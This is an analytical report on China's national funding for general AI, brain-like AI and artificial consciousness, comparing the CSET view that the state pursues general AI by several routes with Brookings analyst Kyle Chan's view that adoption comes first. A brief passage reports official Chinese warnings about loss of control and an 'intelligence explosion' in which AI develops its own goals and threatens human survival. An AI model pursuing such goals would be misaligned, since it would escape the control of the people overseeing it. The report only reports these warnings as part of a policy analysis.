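# China's National Funding for General AI, Brain-like Intelligence and Artificial Consciousness, and How It Compares with Other Countries

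## The agencies, plans and terms behind China's AI research

China has had a national plan for artificial intelligence since July 2017, and the state pays for a wide range of work under it, including software for factories and hospitals, language models, robots and computer models of the brain. Outside observers disagree about whether the state is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and whether it funds research meant to make machines conscious.

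No single agency runs Chinese AI research, so one agency's enthusiasm may be a poor guide to the others' views. Translation is also a problem because the Chinese term that English writers often render as "AGI" can mean something much more modest.

### The terms

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), or "general AI", can mean AGI or merely AI that handles many different tasks. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined its use in hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it or exceed it. They avoid "AGI" where they can because English speakers tend to associate that term with human traits such as emotion, morality and consciousness.

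The translation of *tongyong* can affect whether the 2017 plan seems to refer to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research organisation in Washington, finds "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among the plan's topics and treats this as a sign that the Party had AGI in view from the outset. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, renders the same item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which does not suggest AGI. *Tongyong* can mean either "general" or "common", though the item's place in a list of big-data topics favours "common".

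The other terms have clearer meanings. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text. Today's leading AI systems build on LLMs. Embodied AI learns by acting through a body in a real or simulated environment. Artificial consciousness would mean that a machine has subjective experience or self-awareness, which is different from being capable.

Brain-like intelligence (类脑智能) is AI whose algorithms or chips copy structures or processes of the brain. The degree of resemblance varies widely. Hannas and colleagues found some Chinese researchers running accurate mathematical models of real brain processes, and others using ordinary machine learning and then likening its successes to what brains do. In the loosest usage, researchers call any AI "brain-inspired" because intelligence first came from brains.

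A system can be general without being brain-like. Hannas and colleagues cite GPT-3, the language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, as an example of software with wide uses. People applied it to customer service, therapy, disinformation and fiction. It is general in this modest sense, but well short of AGI. Its designers did not model it on any brain circuit, and its artificial "neurons" are units of arithmetic that only loosely resemble nerve cells.

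A system can also be brain-like without being conscious. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a software platform from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that models brain areas with spiking neural networks. The units in a spiking network send brief timed pulses, as nerve cells do, whereas those in an ordinary network pass continuous values. The researchers used the platform to give robots a version of the mirror test, which psychologists use to look for self-recognition in chimpanzees and dolphins. Three identical robots move their arms at random in front of a mirror, and each has to work out which reflection is its own.

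During training, a network that stands in for one brain region, the inferior parietal lobule, links the angle of the robot's own arm to the angle that its camera detects. In the mirror test, that network predicts what the robot should see when it moves. A second network, which stands in for the insula, becomes active when the prediction matches what the camera detects, and the robot identifies the matching reflection as its own. Zeng and colleagues say the model has a "preliminary ability to perceive and understand itself". That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the result is no evidence that the robot experiences anything, because a short conventional program could pass the same test by comparing two sets of angles.

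### Who decides and who pays

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans under the direction of the Communist Party. In the 2017 plan, it gave overall coordination to a leading group on science reform and put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the large AI projects, with a dedicated office inside the ministry. In 2023, the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministries to set priorities for science as a whole. The science ministry does the commission's office work, and it gave up reviewing individual projects in the same reorganisation.

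The State Council called its design for AI funding "1 + N". The "1" is a national megaproject for new-generation AI, and the "N" is the existing programmes that the State Council wanted to coordinate, including a separate megaproject on brain science. The government made brain research a major project before AI. Hannas and Chang point out in *China's “New Generation” AI-Brain Project* that the government's 2016 list of major science projects included brain science and brain-inspired research but not AI.

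The science ministry published the guides that tell researchers what they can apply for under the AI megaproject, from the *Guide to the 2018 Projects* to the *Guide to the 2022 Projects* (2022). By 2026 other bodies had taken over. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is responsible for the 2026 projects in "Brain Science and Brain-inspired Research" and issued the notice on them (2026). The AI megaproject now has its own programme office. NYU Shanghai (2026) passed on the office's first open call of the year to its staff in June, in *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”*.

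All six tasks in that call for the national AI megaproject concern AI for science rather than AGI. They cover software agents that form hypotheses and design experiments, scientific datasets, computing systems for research, and tools that catch false citations and impossible experiments. In its guide to the call, the first batch of open projects for 2026, the programme office also restates the aim of making China a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications. The guide covers only the first batch, so the year's programme may include other work.

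The NSFC, which sits under the science ministry, is the main state funder of grants to individual scholars. Hannas and Chang trace its move into the field to August 2017, when it invited proposals for 25 AI projects, most of them related to the brain. In January 2018 it made AI a separate funding category, with nine subcategories for work that draws on cognitive science and neuroscience, from models of attention to brain-like chips. One of its programmes seeks AI that is "explainable and generalizable" ("generalizable" again translates *tongyong*), and its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* supports generative large models as well as brain-inspired ones. The 2026 guide to the same programme describes deep learning as fragile, opaque and dependent on large amounts of data, and calls for a method that works across problems without masses of labelled examples.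 That is an ordinary research goal that doesn't require any interest in AGI.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works more closely with companies. It publishes lists of technical tasks, and firms and institutes compete to take them on. Officials call this "unveiling the list and taking command" (揭榜挂帅). The ministry also helps write technical standards, as in its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) for the AI industry.

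The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) both does research and funds it. Its institutes include the Institute of Automation, where the BrainCog team works, and Hannas and Chang list CAS among the bodies that have announced grants for brain-related AI. CAS scientists sometimes combine the terms for general AI and brain-inspired AI. In a 2023 CAS report, *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence*, BrainCog's leader, Zeng Yi, presents a new method as a step in research on "general brain-inspired cognitive intelligence".

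Provinces and cities add programmes of their own, often under the national names. Guangdong's guide to "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" projects for 2019 required winners to put their results to use inside the province. In August 2019 the science ministry also invited cities to apply to become AI pilot zones, under guidelines that CSET has translated. At a press conference in autumn 2026, the science minister, Yin Hejun, presented central spending as a way to draw more research money from local governments and firms, according to ChinaTechNews in *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026).

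Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, shows how loosely a local government can use the national terms. In a joint notice (2026) with a guide to the province's major projects for that year, its science and finance departments call for breakthroughs in "general AI" with powers of perception, cognition and decision. The first task under that heading is to build language models for particular industries.

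### From a plan to a grant

Spiking neural networks make a good case to follow from top to bottom, because the subject turns up at each level.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed eight areas of basic AI theory. The seventh, brain-inspired computing, includes topics such as brain-inspired perception, learning and memory. The plan named these topics but did not yet offer funding that researchers could apply for.

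The science ministry then turned the headings into tasks with the help of outside experts. In the proposed guide to the first batch of 2020 projects, the task on brain-inspired network models called for a model on the scale of a million neurons or more, and for analysis of high-resolution recordings from across the cerebral cortex. The ministry dropped both requirements from its final *Guide to the 2020 Projects*, presumably so that teams without their own brain data could apply. Its draft of the 2022 guide, released for comment, proposed work on the theory of "more general" AI.

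The final 2020 guide has 22 tasks. Task 1.2 is to develop a spiking network that perceives, learns and decides, which could be tested on drones or robots. The ministry required one model to support at least five learning, memory and decision tasks, and the team to release its data, models and code. It offered to fund up to four projects, each with no more than two participating institutions.

Then came the competition. The ministry set out the procedure most fully a year later, in its notice on the 2021 project guide (2021), and it ran as follows:

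1. The applicants submit a pre-proposal of about 3,000 characters. They have at least 50 days from the guide's publication to do so.
2. A recommending body, such as a central ministry or a provincial science department, vets the pre-proposal and forwards it.
3. A specialised management agency runs a first review on paper. It keeps three to four times as many applications as it means to fund. If no more teams apply than there are places, the ministry normally withdraws the task and reissues it later.
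4. The surviving teams have 30 days to file a full proposal, and the project leader defends it before experts by video.
5. The best proposals win funding.

The ministry barred the experts who had helped write the guide from applying. For a task with only one or two places, it would normally fund a single project. But if the top two proposals scored about the same and took clearly different technical routes, it could fund both, assess them partway through and then decide how to continue.

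Outsiders mostly see the grants themselves in the funding statements of research papers. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to train such networks, lists five NSFC contracts and a project of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen. Nothing in the funding statement connects this money to the ministry's task 1.2, but it shows that state grants reached work on spiking networks through a second channel, much as one would expect from "1 + N".

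How much a reader can infer from a document depends on what kind of document it is. A phrase in a State Council plan commits nobody to a particular experiment, whereas a numbered task with a quota of projects and a list of minimum results comes close. The more informative documents are also harder to get. For example, the ministry restricted its 2022 guide to registered users of its online system, and outsiders can read it because a copy appeared on a Peking University website.

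### Main documents, 2016 to 2026

- March 2016: approval of the China Brain Project
- 2016: National Science and Technology Innovation Programs for the 13th Five-Year Plan
- July 2017: New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan)
- April 2018: Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education
- 2018: first project guide of the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" megaproject
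- August 2019: guidelines for national AI pilot zones
- 2020, July 2021 and August 2022: further project guides of the AI megaproject
- 2024: the industry ministry's guidelines on standards for the AI industry
- 2025: NSFC guide on explainable and generalizable AI
- August 2025: State Council opinions on the "AI Plus" action (OODA Loop carries an English version)
- March 2026: 15th Five-Year Plan
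- March 2026: NSFC notice on "Brain Science and Brain-inspired Research"
- June 2026: first open call of the AI megaproject under its new programme office

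## The case that the Chinese state is pursuing general AI by several routes

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have made the fullest case that China has a state programme to reach general AI. Hannas was once the CIA's senior expert in analysing public material about China, and the two still work in that way: they read what Chinese agencies and scientists publish and look for a common direction. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, gave the argument its sharpest form. It runs as follows:

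1. General AI is a goal of the Chinese state, and not just of some Chinese scientists.
2. The state backs several routes to it at once: LLMs, brain-like AI, embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer.
3. American and European developers have bet almost entirely on LLMs.
4. If LLMs fall short, China could get to general AI first, by a route that few people elsewhere are watching.

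By this argument, China could win without matching American companies in chips or model size. Hannas and colleagues therefore think it "dangerously misleading" to treat the race as a single contest over data, chips, talent and energy.

### The goal and the routes

Hannas and Chang trace the goal to the 2017 plan, which also seeks a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and colleagues explained in 2022 that being first might matter a great deal because a capable enough AI could help build its own successor, and the leading country might then keep pulling further ahead.

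Hannas and Chang told *The Diplomat* that Chinese writers use the ambiguous term for general AI interchangeably with "AGI", though CSET's own translators think it usually means something more modest.

Later official statements support the argument more firmly. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI, with four items on LLMs followed by one on "exploring new paths" through embodied and brain-like AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, said China must explore the development of general AI "in multiple ways". The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for exploring paths to general AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can hardly mean only a chatbot with many uses.

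CSET has recently paid most attention to embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes why it might lead to AGI. A robot learns from the world itself rather than from people's descriptions of it. It can draw data from the whole environment it works in, and robots on one network could pool what each has learned. The paper also lists official support from 2023 to October 2025, when the Party's Central Committee named embodied AI among the technologies it wanted to develop faster. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a grading scale for embodied systems with AGI as the top grade.

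Many of the other entries on that list are about robots as an industry. Beijing's action plan of February 2025, for example, aims to deploy about 10,000 robots and build a local industry worth 100 billion yuan. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, from a German research institute on China, confirms that the state supports the field heavily, but attributes this to Xi Jinping's hope that technology will solve economic and social problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, also points to China's slow economy and ageing population, and adds that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI. State support is therefore well documented, but only some of the documents explicitly link it to AGI.

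The stated aim is clearer for brain-like AI. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2016 article in which leaders of the China Brain Project set out to imitate the brain "at multiple levels" and hoped to make a general AI that could handle many tasks, learn and adapt. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began a project to map the brain's functional connections in 2012 and expanded it in 2015 to include brain-inspired AI.

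Brain-computer interfaces fit the argument least well. In theory, they would connect people and machines closely enough for the pair to do what neither could do alone, rather than make the machine itself general. CSET's researchers searched for Chinese work on these interfaces and found 4,078 papers, only a few of which had a specific AGI focus.

Hannas and colleagues also suggest a political motive for looking beyond LLMs. Nobody can fully inspect or control what happens inside a large statistical model, which makes its output hard to censor. A system with built-in values might be easier for the Party to control. This is their inference about the leadership's thinking, though some Chinese scientists argue for building values into AI.

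### How CSET gathers its evidence

CSET's researchers combine scientists' public statements, official plans and funding guides, and research papers, so they can check each kind of source against the others. For instance, a scientist may praise brain-like AI in a speech to attract funding, but the speech is stronger evidence if the same person also publishes on the subject.

*China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) describes how CSET found relevant papers. The researchers first listed abilities that AI lacked at the time, such as common sense and memory of particular events, and sorted them into a dozen topics. They wrote search terms for each topic in Chinese and English, searched academic databases and the internet, and had an expert assess the results. To identify the most promising papers, they gave two points for the expert's approval and one each for a strong journal, a national funder,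 frequent citation or frequent downloading. A paper with three points qualified, and the researchers then searched for more work by its authors. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors, nearly all published from 2018 to 2022.

The collection shows that many Chinese scientists work on problems whose solution might contribute to general AI, but it is harder to tell whether that is why they work on them. Only 61 of the 850 papers discuss AGI in general terms, and most of the rest concern topics such as perception, reinforcement learning and specialised chips. The researchers also counted machine learning aimed at human-like abilities, even when it didn't draw on brain science. Scientists in any country with a large AI sector study these topics, so the papers can't show that China is unusual without a matching search for another country,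 such as the United States.

CSET acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert's choices and that its method may miss the direction or scale of China's effort, partly because countries keep some strategic research secret. The researchers discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, so the collection does not show how much Chinese AI research is aimed at general AI. CSET also accepts that modelling human thought may not be the quickest or most likely way to AGI.

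For the January 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues asked more narrowly whether Chinese scientists look for other routes to general AI because they see faults in LLMs. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards that contained terms for both general AI and LLMs. They found about 35 with mainly Chinese authors in CSET's database and 43 more through web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. An expert read the remaining 63 and picked out 24 as examples of work on problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

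Some of the 24 papers do take another approach, including two on spiking neural networks co-written by Zeng Yi, one on an agent that acts in a three-dimensional world, and one on a chip that computes with light. But about half have language models in their titles, and several of those are about improving LLMs, which a company pursuing only LLMs would also want to do. One surveys the causes of false statements by LLMs and ways to reduce them, and another is about more efficient ways to adapt a trained model to new tasks.

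The sample is also weighted towards one researcher. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and rejects LLMs as a route to general AI, wrote or co-wrote six of the 24 papers.

The survey shows interest that is probably sincere, since several prominent scientists who publicly doubt that LLMs alone will be enough, including Zhu and Zeng, have also published research on the problem. But the survey covers 24 hand-picked papers and does not measure how much money or computing power the work receives, what share of Chinese research it makes up, or whether any of it is succeeding.

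CSET's researchers have been cautious about whether China will succeed. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues reported that some Chinese scientists thought AGI might someday come out of brain-related research, but found no indication that any "breakthrough" was imminent. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in the United States, told them that the Academy's brain-mapping project had so far brought "only modest new scientific insights". In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues called China's momentum in embodied AI "undeniable", but warned that giving an AI a body would not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the research might just produce more useful robots.

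### The bet on one route

The argument depends as much on its claim about Western developers as on its claims about China. Hannas and colleagues call Western research a "monoculture", in which companies with money at stake promote LLMs and leave little room for other work. They quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who complained in 2024 that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that larger models alone would never equal human intelligence, that developers would have to add modules and eventually a body, and that China understood this.

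The contrast has some basis, but it is less sharp than it sounds. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most resources in China also went to approaches based on big data and heavy computing. American companies also work on more than language. Qian notes that Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models, which predict how a physical environment will respond to an action. The January 2025 study found faults in LLMs, such as weak reasoning, but in models that are now about two years old.

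The routes also overlap. In its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, China's industry ministry called for a robot "brain" based on large AI models. Pu Muming, a leading neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, likewise expects an LLM to serve as the brain of a robot. Robots that depend on LLMs may therefore share any limit LLMs reach, but if LLMs keep improving, the companies with the best ones will have a head start in robotics. Spiking networks are a better example of a separate route, because they change how the network itself computes.

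Hannas and colleagues compare general AI with solar panels to show what a patient state can do. Early this century, the Chinese government decided that the country should lead the world in solar power. It supported domestic manufacturers and research into more efficient panels. Production grew, and China now makes at least 75 percent of the world's panels. They suggest that investing in routes to general AI other than LLMs might repeat that success in a more important field.

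The comparison rightly shows that the Chinese government can stick to an industrial goal for decades, but it is a poor guide to general AI. Solar panels already worked when the government chose them, everyone agreed that a better panel gave more power for less money, and manufacturers could get there partly by making more of them. Mass production is not much help with general AI, because nobody has a working system to copy. Hannas and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that no one knows how advanced AI will come about and that there are no metrics for progress towards it.

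It might help with robot bodies. China has the world's largest stock of industrial robots, and MERICS finds that it is quickly building a domestic supply chain for humanoid hardware. But the humanoid sector still depends on chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

### Frontier research and adoption as one strategy

In the Jamestown Foundation analysis *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that Party policy rests on "two inseparable pillars". One is frontier research, which could give China an AGI under its own control. The other is the spread of AI through the economy, which brings growth and political legitimacy in the meantime. On this reading, heavy spending on AI for factories does not mean Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

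Johnson sees the two pillars in what the Party calls the new whole-nation system, under which it directs state bodies, laboratories and firms toward a shared technical goal. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards for testing models. Firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are then supposed to apply the results on a large scale. Hannas and colleagues at CSET agree in part, and say that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see no contradiction between practical uses of AI and the pursuit of AGI.

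But Johnson's claim doesn't depend on CSET's argument about several routes. China could follow a two-part strategy with LLMs alone, and Johnson gives much weight to R1, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He says its release in early 2025 helped persuade Beijing that AGI was within reach.

His best evidence concerns local governments. The city of Beijing backed the founding of BIGAI in 2020, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited work on general AI that covered embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. His claims about the central leadership rely more on inference. He says Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used", and he finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in another Politburo session in April 2025. He also counts the industry ministry's plans for "general large models" as part of the AGI effort,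 although the later Five-Year Plan lists such models and general AI separately.

Johnson's reading is also hard to test. If wider use of AI counts as evidence that Beijing wants AGI, hardly any AI policy could count against that reading. A better test would be a case in which frontier research and adoption needed the same money or chips and officials had to choose between them, but Johnson does not offer one.

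Qian accepts that AGI has entered national policy but doubts that the leadership is driving the effort, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will be decisive). Qian argues that the push comes from scientists and companies, who present their AGI research in the language of official plans for AI adoption. The shortage of advanced chips also gives them a reason to favour theories in which robots and real-world data matter more than computing power. If that is right, the variety that CSET attributes to state direction is due in large part to researchers adapting to limited resources.

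## The case that Beijing puts adoption first

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, goes further than Qian and doubts that China's leaders are aiming for AGI at all. Chan (2026) writes in *Does China care about AGI?* that American and Chinese officials roughly agree about what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, but not in AI. Many in Washington think AGI may come soon and give whoever gets it first a lasting advantage. Leaders in Beijing also call AI enormously important, but they talk about using it in factories, hospitals and schools.

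Chan's case rests on four observations. Chinese leaders treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Their speeches and plans are mostly about using it. They have not set up a central project to build AGI. The Chinese who talk most openly about AGI run private companies. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

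Others had reached a similar view earlier. In September 2025 The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* described the idea of an escalating race as a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". But much of the case comes from one analyst, Chan, who also wrote a Brookings commentary, testified to Congress on the subject and was first author of a report on Chinese AI policy for the research organisation RAND, so these are not four independent assessments.

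### A technology like electricity

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use. Its benefits come from years of use, so the country that invents it may not gain the most. Chan compares AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy, with the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, and remarks that nobody "won" the internet.

Xi Jinping made much the same comparison in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, five months after Chan's essay. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the text with a commentary. Early in the speech, Xi recalled the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He later called for upgrading traditional industries and praised AI Plus.

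*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, relies on the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Johnson found a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in the same session. State television's headline called for an "application-oriented approach", and Xi spoke of China's data, industries and large market. Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI. Rinehart's reading is therefore closer to what was said, although a session on applications doesn't rule out other aims.

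The adoption targets are stronger evidence. Under AI Plus, the government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati, in the MERICS commentary *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these numbers as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. Even so, the government has set dates for adoption, while Chan finds no official timetable for an explosive leap in what AI can do.

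Chan gives two further reasons for the lack of urgency. Many people in China doubt that today's methods are enough to reach AGI, and even company founders who want AGI avoid the very short timelines common in America. Chinese experts also tend to think they could catch up if an American company reached it first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works, as they did with electric cars.

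This second reason is weaker, because Chan's examples come from speakers at a technology summit, not officials. It also fits poorly with the 2017 plan, in which the State Council sought a "first-mover advantage".

### Broad support, but no central AGI project

The RAND report *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese government using industrial policy at every level of AI, from chips to applications, including subsidised computing and support for research and talent. A state that expected AGI within a few years would probably concentrate its best chips and researchers in a few places instead.

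The government is also planning a national computing network, which Chan describes as a long-term attempt to make better use of scattered data centres, including new ones in inland provinces. The network might look like the start of a central project, but in February 2026 he found no sign that the state was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres.

The government does run a concentrated programme for semiconductors. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, calls it "Manhattan Project-like" and says that Huawei coordinates chip factories and equipment makers to try to replace nearly every foreign link in the supply chain. So the Chinese state can mobilise around a technical goal. But chips are useful for hospitals, missiles and AGI alike, so the programme doesn't show what the state ultimately wants them for.

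Private founders are much more explicit about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to pass human intelligence and then improve itself. Chan argues that these founders don't speak for the government, and that officials hiding an AGI programme would probably tell them to keep quiet.

Chan acknowledges that China has state-run institutes with general AI in their names, including BIGAI in Beijing and others in Chongqing and Hefei. These institutes are good evidence against a secret programme, but they complicate Chan's argument because they show that parts of the state openly pay for work on general AI. In March 2025, several state-led funds also invested in Zhipu, a private company whose chief executive says it was founded to explore AGI.

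Chan's March 2026 Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese developers as competing to make models cheaper to run, win users around the world and build AI into cars, phones and robots, rather than racing to AGI. To save computing power, many use "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. They also store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

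However, a focus on efficiency is weak evidence of a company's intentions. A company trying to reach AGI with too few chips would want the same savings. DeepSeek, a pioneer of efficient models, is also one of the firms most committed to AGI. Chan himself attributes the focus on efficiency largely to American export controls and a shortage of capital. Chinese developers might well build larger clusters if they had more chips and money.

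### A debate between a Believer and a Skeptic

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a debate between two invented characters in early 2025. The Believer holds that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it. They argue over whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading companies think it is feasible and near, whether investors are funding it, and whether DeepSeek's success has changed any of this.

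The Believer's evidence about policymakers is a 2023 Politburo meeting that stressed developing general AI. The Skeptic replies that *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. Chan uses the same article, but it supports the sceptical side less than either of them suggests. In Chan's translation, general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences "in a human-like way". That describes something well beyond a chatbot with many uses, though short of superintelligence.

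The Skeptic is more convincing about what officials did next. When the industry ministry named general AI as a funding priority, it listed it alongside the metaverse. The projects included data centres with only 1,024 graphics chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Regulators also made the search company Baidu wait months in 2023 before it could release its chatbot to the public, which suggests the government was not in a hurry.

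The Believer's strongest evidence concerns the companies. Several founders say they are working towards AGI, and after DeepSeek's breakthrough Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. A prominent investor who had called believers in AGI "delusional" said DeepSeek was almost changing his mind. The Skeptic answers that hardware companies got the best seats at Xi's meeting, and that Chinese AI start-ups' valuations were still a small fraction of their American rivals'.

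The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about why China had no very large clusters. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that it scattered them among small and often underused sites. If that is right, the chip shortage is only part of the explanation, and another part is that nobody with enough money was convinced that AGI was near.

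ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, particularly on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it. It also criticised its own question for treating "China" as one actor. Some founders dream of AGI, while officials want practical results and investors waver.

ChinaTalk's verdict and the argument by Hannas and colleagues could both be right, because they address different questions. ChinaTalk asked only whether Chinese leaders expect AI to surpass people at essentially all mental work within years, and are investing accordingly. Hannas and colleagues argue that the state wants general AI and supports several routes to it, which it could do over decades.

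### What had changed by late 2026

ChinaTalk said it could signal a change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources or adopted a new tone in their public statements. Chan added three indicators, which are a rush to import the best American chips, a move away from openly released models, and centralised computing, which overlaps with ChinaTalk's point about resources.

There is still little sign of centralised resources. In July 2026 the city of Beijing was planning to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power within six months, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). That is roughly the output of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if the city counts in the usual way. But this is one city's plan, and its stated purpose is a "token economy", in which data centres sell AI output by the token, or fragment of text.

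Talk of mobilisation is more widespread than actual mobilisation. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a group of essays on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, Yang Jianlei calls for the new whole-nation system to support long-term, high-risk basic research in AI. But Yang also describes AI as a "production tool" and urges China to abandon the Western habit of simply piling up computing power and electricity.

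**A new tone** has partly appeared. In January 2026 *People's Daily* ran a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who leads the BrainCog project (Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In his July speech Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for constant work to "forestall loss of control". Sheehan found the closing passage significantly stronger than usual, but cautioned that "loss of control" can mean that the state or a factory loses control, as well as humanity.

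In November 2026 Qiushi went further. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, the journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, though it did not include a call for slower development.

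These statements express worry, which is different from wanting AGI. But they weaken the comparison with electricity, since nobody fears that electricity will develop its own goals. ChinaTalk's Believer had made a similar point, that people who don't believe in truly transformative AI have no reason to fear it. Meanwhile, everyday state media coverage has hardly changed. In August, People's Daily's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) was still about regional industries and commercial deployment.

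After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers. This is some of Chan's best evidence because it shows what China's leaders chose when they could have had more chips. A government that expected AGI in two years would probably have bought every chip it could, but one that expected a contest of ten or twenty years might refuse to depend on a rival's chips, however much it wanted AGI.

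**Closed models.** The evidence here has become mixed since Chan wrote. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July, describes meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name). According to people familiar with the talks, officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not decided whether to do either.

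Later that month Xi publicly encouraged open source. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the leaders of Chinese AI companies felt no official pressure to close their models. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Even a ban on open releases would not be clear evidence of interest in AGI, because officials also worry about cyberattacks and could restrict powerful hacking tools for that reason alone.

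### Telling the two readings apart

Hannas and colleagues, like Johnson, can reply that adoption is part of the pursuit of general AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* makes this case using one city, where applying AI to real problems is supposed to help it become more general. The idea is reasonable, since a system that works only in a laboratory is not very general, and companies can spend what they earn from customers on research.

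How officials divide scarce chips would be better evidence of their priorities than their speeches about factories. Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. If officials rationed the best chips, giving laboratories priority over businesses for large training runs would support the argument that general AI comes first, while giving hospitals and manufacturers priority would support Chan's view that adoption does.

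It would also help to know how the government judges the institutes it funds. Chan's reading implies that officials will eventually want products from institutes such as BIGAI, and will cut their funding if none appear. If the government keeps funding an institute for ten years because it is making progress on reasoning or learning, even though it has no products to sell, then at least part of the state wants general AI for its own sake.

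## The reasons Chinese officials and scientists give

Chinese leaders explain at length why they want AI, but seldom why they want general AI. Most of their reasons would apply equally well to narrow AI, such as software that schedules trains. The argument for going beyond today's models comes mainly from scientists, several of whom run institutes that would benefit if the state accepted it.

### Being first

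The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI in 2017. On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in the field, according to the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the meeting, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), in the official English-language newspaper China Daily, reported the session under a subheading about the nation's striving for "first-mover advantage".

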